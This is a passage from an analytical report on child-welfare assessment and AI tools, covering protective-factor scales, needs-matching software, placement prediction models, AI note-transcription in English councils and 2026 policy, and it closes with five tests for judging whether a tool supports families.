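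Using half of the sample, the researchers found that the items formed three groups, about the child, the family and the community. These groups broadly fit the other half, though one of the four measures of fit narrowly missed the researchers' own standard (0.084, where they wanted 0.08 or less). The scale also correlated with an existing measure of protective factors and with a questionnaire on childhood trauma. These are good signs that it measures something coherent. The researchers did not follow the children to see who came to harm, so they could not test whether the scale improves predictions.

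The scale does handle uncertainty better than CANS. A worker gives 2 when there is clear evidence of a protective factor, 1 when there are signs of it but no confirmation, and 0 only when there is clear evidence that the factor is absent. The worker who had never spoken to the grandmother could not justify a 0.

The Tennessee data allow a limited test with a different outcome, the number of placements. Two CANS items rated how well a young person got on with other children and with adults, and a high score meant that the strength was missing. Young people with high scores had slightly more placements (a correlation of 0.16), but the link was no longer statistically significant once Vreeland and colleagues controlled for behaviour, school problems and the other measures. Although two items about social skills are a poor substitute for a full set of protective factors, the result suggests that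 strengths may largely repeat information that a model already has from the problems.

Protective factors may still be useful for judging whether help has worked. García-Mollá and colleagues argue that they are better for this than risk factors, many of which are hard to change. For example, the mother in the invented family could gain a friend who takes the child to school.

Using protective factors for prediction can disadvantage families without them. A mother who has moved across the country to escape a violent man may have no relatives nearby, and a model could give her a higher risk score because of that. The same fact could help her if an agency rated her support in order to find her some.

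### Wrong items, wrong use and the limits of prediction

The items in Wisconsin's level of need leave out strengths and treat running away to a grandmother the same as running away to a stranger. The state could correct this by adding the question about a safe destination and by recording "no strength found" separately from "nobody has asked". Before using the new rules, it could apply them to old assessments to see how many children would change level.

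Better items would not have helped the Midwestern agency, because payments were influencing the ratings. If the state had paid more for children with many strengths, workers would soon have found more strengths. The remedy is to set payments another way, such as a fixed amount for each type of home, or to guarantee them for a year so that foster parents don't lose money when a child recovers. The trafficking checklist had a similar problem. Staff valued its questions but objected to the automatic referral.

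Even honest ratings on well-chosen items would leave much unexplained. It is hard to say how much, because none of these studies used ratings from people with no stake in the result. Tennessee's 11 per cent might rise with more careful assessments, but many of the reasons a child moves or goes home arise after the worker has completed the form. A parent starts drinking again, a foster parent loses a job, a judge postpones a hearing, or a grandmother who helps care for the child falls ill.

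## Can newer data tools support families without ranking them by risk?

Staff at the Midwestern agency liked 7ei partly because its scores had no automatic consequences, whereas a CANS rating could change a foster parent's income. An agency choosing a tool therefore has to consider how it will use the results as well as what the tool measures. Several newer tools help workers find a suitable service, choose a foster home, decide which families to offer help to, or write up a visit, rather than estimate how dangerous a home is. Some of them still contain a risk model, and others produce information that an agency could use to estimate risk.

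### Matching needs to services

After identifying what a family needs, a worker still has to find someone who provides it. For *Personalizing Child Protection*, Bijlsma, Assink and Van der Put (2022) asked 15 Dutch practitioners how they identified needs and chose programmes. Twelve usually relied on their own judgement to identify needs, and three said they did not know the full range of programmes on offer. One usually picked a familiar programme.

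ARIJ-Needs is software that is meant to widen the choice. It applies a model from the treatment of offenders, which holds that help should target the changeable problems that make harm more likely. The worker:

1. goes through a list of changeable risk factors, grouped under parenting, the family, the parents and the child, and ticks each one that seems to be present;
2. presses "search", and the software retrieves programmes that target those factors from a database of 116;
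3. reads about each programme's aims, target group, effectiveness and availability in different regions, and saves the results.

The software does not estimate the chance of harm. Dutch agencies have separate ARIJ tools for immediate safety and future risk, and ARIJ-Needs is for families whose risk is already substantial.

The researchers gave the practitioners a written description of a fictional family with many problems. The practitioners listed an average of 9.07 needs unaided, then 21.67 when they repeated the task with the software. Most of the additional needs concerned the parents, their parenting and the family, which Bijlsma and colleagues consider more predictive of maltreatment than the child's own problems. They wrongly used a statistical test for two separate groups, when the same 15 people had done both tasks, but the difference is large enough to be significant under the correct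 test too.

It is less clear whether the longer lists were better. The practitioners were reading the case for the second time, and a list of possible needs encourages people to tick more of them. Some items overlap, so one problem can count twice. Nobody had established which needs the family had, so the extra ticks could be needs that the practitioners had missed or needs that they ticked to be safe. A plan with 22 aims would also be too much for most parents.

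All 15 practitioners wanted to use the software, and five said it had given them important insights into the programmes available. Three suggested adding protective factors such as social support, because the list contains only problems. For the invented family, the worker might tick financial problems, domestic violence and parental stress. The worker might leave "lack of social support" blank because the grandmother helps, but it would also be blank if nobody had asked about support.

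A family may not get into the right programme even after a search finds it. Twelve of the 15 practitioners named long waiting lists as the main obstacle to suitable help, and one put the average wait at up to several months. Families then receive a less suitable service that has a place available. A search that gives a programme's region but not its waiting time could send the mother to a service that cannot see her until the summer.

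Adding up a list of needs also turns it into a risk score. The developers chose the items because they are associated with maltreatment, so a manager might well treat a family with 22 ticks as more dangerous than one with nine. But in the Dutch study, the same written case produced both totals. The count depended heavily on how the practitioner did the assessment, so an agency that ranked families by it would penalise families with the most thorough workers.

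### Matching children to placements

US federal law now limits residential care to young people whose needs a family setting cannot meet, so agencies want to act before a foster placement breaks down. Chor, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Machine Learning to Support Decision-Making for Placement Stabilization and Preservation*, used the records of 12,621 young people in a large Midwestern state where caseworkers could refer a young person to a programme that helps keep placements going. They trained several models to predict, month by month, who would need the programme in the next six months. They tested each model on data from a later period than its training data, as an agency would have to do in practice.

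The researchers focused on the 100 young people with the highest predicted need, a number based on the programme's expected capacity. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best. Its precision, the share of those chosen who needed the programme, was ten times the baseline.

A model can be ten times as precise as random selection and still make many errors. In a hypothetical state, 100 of the 5,000 young people in care, or 2 per cent, will need the programme, which has 100 places. Filling those places at random would reach about two of the young people who need it, and a model ten times as precise would reach 20. The other 80 places would go to young people who did not need them, and 80 who did would miss out.

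These errors are less harmful than the same errors at a hotline, since a child flagged by mistake gets extra support instead of an investigation. The important predictors included past placement changes, which may reflect a shortage of foster homes more than anything about the child. Here, that history makes the child more likely to be offered support. The errors that do harm are those where the model misses young people who need support, especially if caseworkers stop making their own referrals.

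A model of this kind has to infer need from records. If the records contain only caseworkers' referrals, the model will reproduce their habits, and a withdrawn child whom nobody thought to refer will rank low. An agency could also use the list for the opposite of its purpose, by moving the 100 young people into residential care before their foster placements failed. Chor and colleagues compared machine-learning models with conventional regression, but an agency would also need to compare a model with its own caseworkers' choices before using it.

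Outcome Referrals, a Massachusetts company, is testing a different tool, the Placement Success Predictor, with Iowa's child welfare agency. According to the trial's registration, *Predict the Best Level of Care Placement for Each Child's Behavioral Health*, the tool estimates how likely a child is to do well in each type of placement. It uses data from a behavioural health questionnaire that Iowa already requires, which covers areas such as depression, violence and suicidal thoughts. The trial aims to include 300 young people and randomly selects whose predictions the clinical team receives. The main outcome is the questionnaire score about three months later. The registration gives no results yet.

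Random assignment is valuable here because the records show only how a child did in the placement the team chose. Teams may have sent children with different problems to different places, as in the Illinois study of CANS. The trial avoids this difficulty by testing whether children do better when their team has the predictions, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

The trial has its own weaknesses. The same team may handle children from both groups, and what it learns from one child's predictions could influence its plans for a child without them. Three months is a short time to judge a foster home. The company that sponsors the trial has an interest in the result. If the people who fill in the later questionnaire know which children had predictions, their hopes for the tool could affect their answers.

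An ethics board approved the company's request to waive consent, so a parent or teenager may never learn that a prediction influenced where the child went to live. The registration also doesn't mention any measure of strengths. The team in the invented case could not learn from a prediction about relatives in general whether this particular grandmother could cope. Some of the federally funded pilots will also work on foster placements and could test whether adding facts about particular carers improves the match.

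### Offering help to selected families

Allegheny County uses prediction to offer help as well as to screen referrals. Its Hello Baby programme offers voluntary support to families with new babies, and a predictive risk model helps the county decide which families to offer the most intensive support. The programme still ranks families by risk, but a high score leads to an offer that parents can refuse.

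If a flag leads only to a phone call about a free parenting service, the county can accept more false positives than if each flag led to an investigation. This holds only if parents can refuse without consequences. A mother who grew up in care may say no because she does not want officials in her home. If the refusal goes on file and a hotline screener later reads it as a sign that she avoids help, the offer was not really voluntary. A county that runs both a support programme and a hotline needs a rule against sharing scores or refusals between them. Even then, a support worker who sees a child in danger has to report it, and parents should hear this before they accept.

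Families may also object to the way the county found them. *Using Artificial Intelligence in public services*, by Edwards, Gorin and Gillies, reports research with British parents about linking records to find families for services. Marginalised parents, whom such systems are most likely to pick out, were especially distrustful and the least likely to think the systems legitimate. This distrust is a practical problem as well as a moral one, because a voluntary programme cannot help people who decline it. Every expectant mother in Flint could get the payments, and nearly all accepted them.

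The same flag can also serve different purposes. According to the University of Bristol's *The (problematic) rise of predictive analytics in children’s social care*, one study identified 53 UK councils that used predictive systems in child and family welfare. Some of these systems' scores concern debt, homelessness or ill health, and others concern future maltreatment. A council could respond to a debt flag by offering advice on benefits or by looking more closely at the children.

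Agencies can use prediction without singling out any family. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools*, an English government document from 2024, gives the example of forecasting how many care placements an area will need, and adds that even this requires robust scrutiny. Aislinn Conrad, a social work researcher at the University of Iowa and a former child protection investigator, makes a similar suggestion in Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026). An agency could look for communities where housing is unstable, carers are under stress or services are inadequate, and send resources there. This would not label any parent, but sending more investigators instead of more childcare would defeat the purpose.

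Such forecasts are limited by the data agencies keep. Research in Practice's *Ethical and effective use of children's information* finds that English councils' information consists largely of legal categories, thresholds and performance measures, and does not adequately show what children need. A council can use a forecast built on past placements to estimate how many foster homes to recruit, but not to learn how many of the children placed could have stayed at home if their families had received practical help, such as someone bringing breakfast.

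### Recording and summarising visits

English councils have adopted language models mainly to reduce paperwork. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of heads of data and digital services, which 110 of 151 councils answered. Seventy-nine per cent said their children's services used AI. Of these, 95 per cent used Microsoft Copilot, a general office assistant, and 53 per cent used Magic Notes, which is designed for social care.

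A transcription tool records a conversation and turns it into text, which a language model then summarises under the headings of a standard form. The worker is supposed to correct the draft before it goes on file. This is attractive for strength-based work because a worker who is not typing can look at the mother, and a transcript preserves what she said in her own words. By contrast, 17 per cent of the councils relied on handwritten notes that somebody typed up later.

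Social workers often like the tools. One Scottish social work director said at a webinar run by CELCIS, a children's care research centre, that a demonstration of Magic Notes "blew me away". The best-known figures on time come from adult social care in Swindon, where a pilot cut administrative time by 63 per cent. The average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to one and a half.

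The conversation itself also went from 90 minutes to 30. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) presents this as a benefit. Some of the lost hour may have been note-taking. But a frightened parent needs time to mention the neighbour who helped or the month when things went well, so a child protection team that copied Swindon could lose the part of the visit when strengths come up.

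The most detailed research on AI transcription tools in social work is a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that studies the effects of data and AI. Its researchers spoke to 39 social workers in 17 councils. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that many social workers had saved time, but that the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". The tools' errors included a false warning of suicidal thoughts, which has reached official records in some cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Christian policy charity CARE.

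In child protection, an invented line like that could do serious harm. If the mother said she was too tired to get up some mornings and the summary recorded that she had suicidal thoughts, the next worker to open the file might call an emergency meeting about the child. The mistake would look like a professional's observation, and a later risk model could use it as a fact.

### What a summary can leave out

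A worker who was in the room will probably notice a claim that the mother never made, but an omission is much harder to notice because the remaining sentences may all be true. Suppose the mother says, "He turned up in the second month, but I kept the door locked, rang my neighbour and called the police," and the draft reads, "Former partner attended the property. Police were called." The draft is accurate but doesn't show that the mother did anything. On a Signs of Safety map, her original sentence would be the best evidence of existing safety in the case.

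The form's headings affect what the summary keeps. If the headings are "incidents" and "concerns", the sentence about the former partner goes under "incidents". Adding a heading for what each adult did to protect the child would create a place to record the mother's actions. Councils can change their forms cheaply, but a new heading can also lead a language model to fill it with unsupported compliments, such as "Mum is very resilient".

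Tools that search old files can also steer workers toward risk, depending on what they ask. A worker who asks for every mention of violence will get a list much like a risk checklist without the scores. If the worker asks who has looked after the child when things went wrong, the same software may find a grandmother who helped, but only if someone recorded it.

Most people involved rely on a human check to catch mistakes. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, studied public attitudes, which earlier research had largely ignored. According to slides on the findings from York Law School's Administrative Fairness Lab, people were fairly happy with a "digital scribe" if a human checked its output, and strongly disliked having no human involved, especially in social care. People imagining an assessment have less at stake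 than a parent who could lose a child, so parents under investigation may well want more than a check by the investigator.

The check may also be weaker than it sounds. According to a passage from the Ada Lovelace study in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are and what they think human oversight means. Careful checking also takes up some of the time the tool saved, so a worker with several more visits to write up has good reason to skim.

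Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* raises concerns about a study's finding that some social workers use AI transcription tools uncritically to complete parts of care plans or rewrite key documents. The tool then influences decisions about a family, although the council bought it to take notes.

Researchers could measure what the summaries leave out. With the family's permission, they could record visits and ask the parents and an independent social worker to mark every statement about who protects the child and how. They could then count how many of those statements appear in the tool's summary and how many appear in a worker's ordinary notes. Ordinary notes omit things too, so the software might do better. Researchers could also use the recordings to count the false statements each method adds.

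### English policy on AI in 2026

The Department for Education's *AI & technology in children's social care* (2026) asked for evidence in March and acknowledged that the government had limited information about how councils used these tools, which were already common. Only 4 per cent of councils in the Local Government Association's survey had an AI strategy specific to children's services, though 38 per cent had one for the whole council and 74 per cent had guidance for staff.

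National guidance followed on 20 November 2026, when the Department for Education and the health department jointly issued *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026). It is mainly for councils and covers children and adults. It is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. The press release mentions transcribing and summarising notes, translation, searching long case histories and finding gaps in support, but not predicting which children will come to harm. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children and families, welcomed the guidance and said that organisations must take responsibility for governing the use of AI. That would be a change for the social workers in the Ada Lovelace study who assumed all the responsibility was theirs.

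Practitioners have also asked for clear limits. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes meetings that the Department for Education commissioned with hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. Participants agreed that professional judgement must remain central, which the organisers call "a red line", and worried about consent, accuracy and trust. A document from techUK, which represents technology companies, reports little evidence that AI makes decisions automatically in frontline children's services. This is consistent with the figure of 53 councils with predictive systems, because a flag that a worker reads before deciding is not an automated decision, although it can still influence the worker.

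In *Predictive AI in children's social care*, the family law barrister Bath (2026) thinks guidance is not enough. She wants councils to pause before going further with predictive tools, and legislators to introduce stronger legal, evaluative and procedural safeguards. Her main reason is that badly designed or carelessly used tools could do "significant and often irreversible damage", particularly to marginalised groups.

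Her argument for a pause is strongest for scores that can lead to an investigation or a removal, because correcting the software would not undo the harm. The argument against waiting is that children also come to harm under present practice, and that a score seems to have helped in Colorado, though an English council using a different model could not assume the same result. A sensible compromise would allow such scores only in independently evaluated trials until one had shown a benefit in England. A pause on prediction would not address false statements in case notes, which need separate rules.

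Many councils would struggle to check a predictive model themselves. In the survey, a third of councils had data staff who used statistical analysis, and about half of those councils considered the staff well trained in it.

### Five tests for a supportive tool

Conrad's proposals are a starting point for judging all these types of tools. She wants families to have a say in how agencies use AI, to understand why an algorithm has flagged them and to be able to contest decisions. She also wants agencies to check for bias before adopting a system and regularly afterwards, and to use the technology to find housing, childcare and services for families instead of increasing surveillance. She is concerned about her own state, where the human services department and Google began working on VISION, an AI-based case management system, in February 2026. She thinks such systems could treat a family's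 public benefits or unstable housing as signs of risk, when both are also reasons to help.

Her list does not settle what an agency should do when family members disagree, and it omits whether the housing or childcare is available. The problems with the tools described above suggest five questions an agency could ask before buying one.

1. What does the tool predict or record? "Need" may turn out to mean past referrals, and "success" a questionnaire score after three months. If the agency cannot name the recorded event or statement behind the output, it cannot tell what a high number means.
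2. Can the family see the output and correct it? Each person's access has to be separate. A violent former partner with a right to see "the family's" record could read what the mother told the worker about him, and where she plans to go.
3. Can a strength change the decision? A box for strengths is not enough, as CANS showed. The agency should be able to give an example in which a grandmother's help leads to a different plan.
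4. Can the output trigger an investigation? This includes indirect routes, such as a saved list of needs that a hotline screener can open two years later.
5. Does the help exist? The tool should show a service with a free place, how long the family would wait and what it would cost them.

A tool can fail one of these tests and still be useful. For example, a forecast of how many foster homes an agency needs contains no information about a particular family to correct. For tools that deal with individual families, the fourth test affects the others. If an output can lead to an investigation, parents have a strong reason to hide the information that would make it accurate, and the agency needs much better evidence before it uses the tool.

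### The tests applied to ARIJ-Needs and AI transcription

| Test | ARIJ-Needs | AI transcription |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts or records | The worker's yes-or-no view of each changeable risk factor | What people said, and a summary of it |
| Whether the family can see and correct it | Only if the worker completes or reviews it with them | Only if the worker shares the draft |
| Whether a strength can change the decision | Hardly, because the list contains only problems | Yes, if it survives in the summary and the worker acts on it |
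| Whether it can trigger an investigation | Not by design, but others may read the saved list | Yes, if someone acts on a false or misleading statement |
| Whether the help exists | It shows regional availability, but waiting lists are long | It does not look for help |

ARIJ-Needs does best on the first test, since anyone can read the list and see what a tick means. The developers could easily correct its main weakness by adding protective factors with three possible answers, "present", "absent" and "not yet asked", and letting them affect the search. If the worker recorded that the grandmother could help in the mornings, the software might rank a school breakfast club below support for relatives who provide care. The worker and the mother could also go through the list together and choose three needs to work on first. The mother might disagree that she has a parenting problem and say instead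 that she has run out of money.

In the Dutch study, the practitioners completed the list from a written case, so no parent could disagree with them. A better trial would randomly assign real families to workers with and without the software. Researchers could then count how many families started a suitable service within a month and ask whether it had helped, which would matter much more than the number of needs on the list.

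Whether transcription tools support families depends more on how a council uses them. The Local Government Association found that only 5 per cent of councils had technology that let parents view their children's records, 14 per cent had technology that let parents contribute, and 4 per cent had technology that let children and young people view their own records. These figures cover digital access, so some families may see their records in other ways. But most councils that can produce a summary within minutes have no equally quick way for a mother to point out errors in it.

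The worker could read the draft aloud before leaving the house, or send the mother her part of it the next day through a channel her former partner cannot access. Her corrections should appear beside the worker's version when they disagree, because a worker may have good reason to doubt her account. She should be able to refuse the recording without this counting as poor cooperation. For statements that could lead to urgent action, such as a mention of suicide or a new injury, the council could require the worker to replay that part of the recording before the statement goes on file.

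With these changes, transcription would give the mother a fairer record, and ARIJ-Needs would give her worker a better idea of where to look for help. Neither tool would shorten a waiting list, but an agency could count the services that workers searched for and could not get, with families' names removed, and use that count to decide what to fund next.
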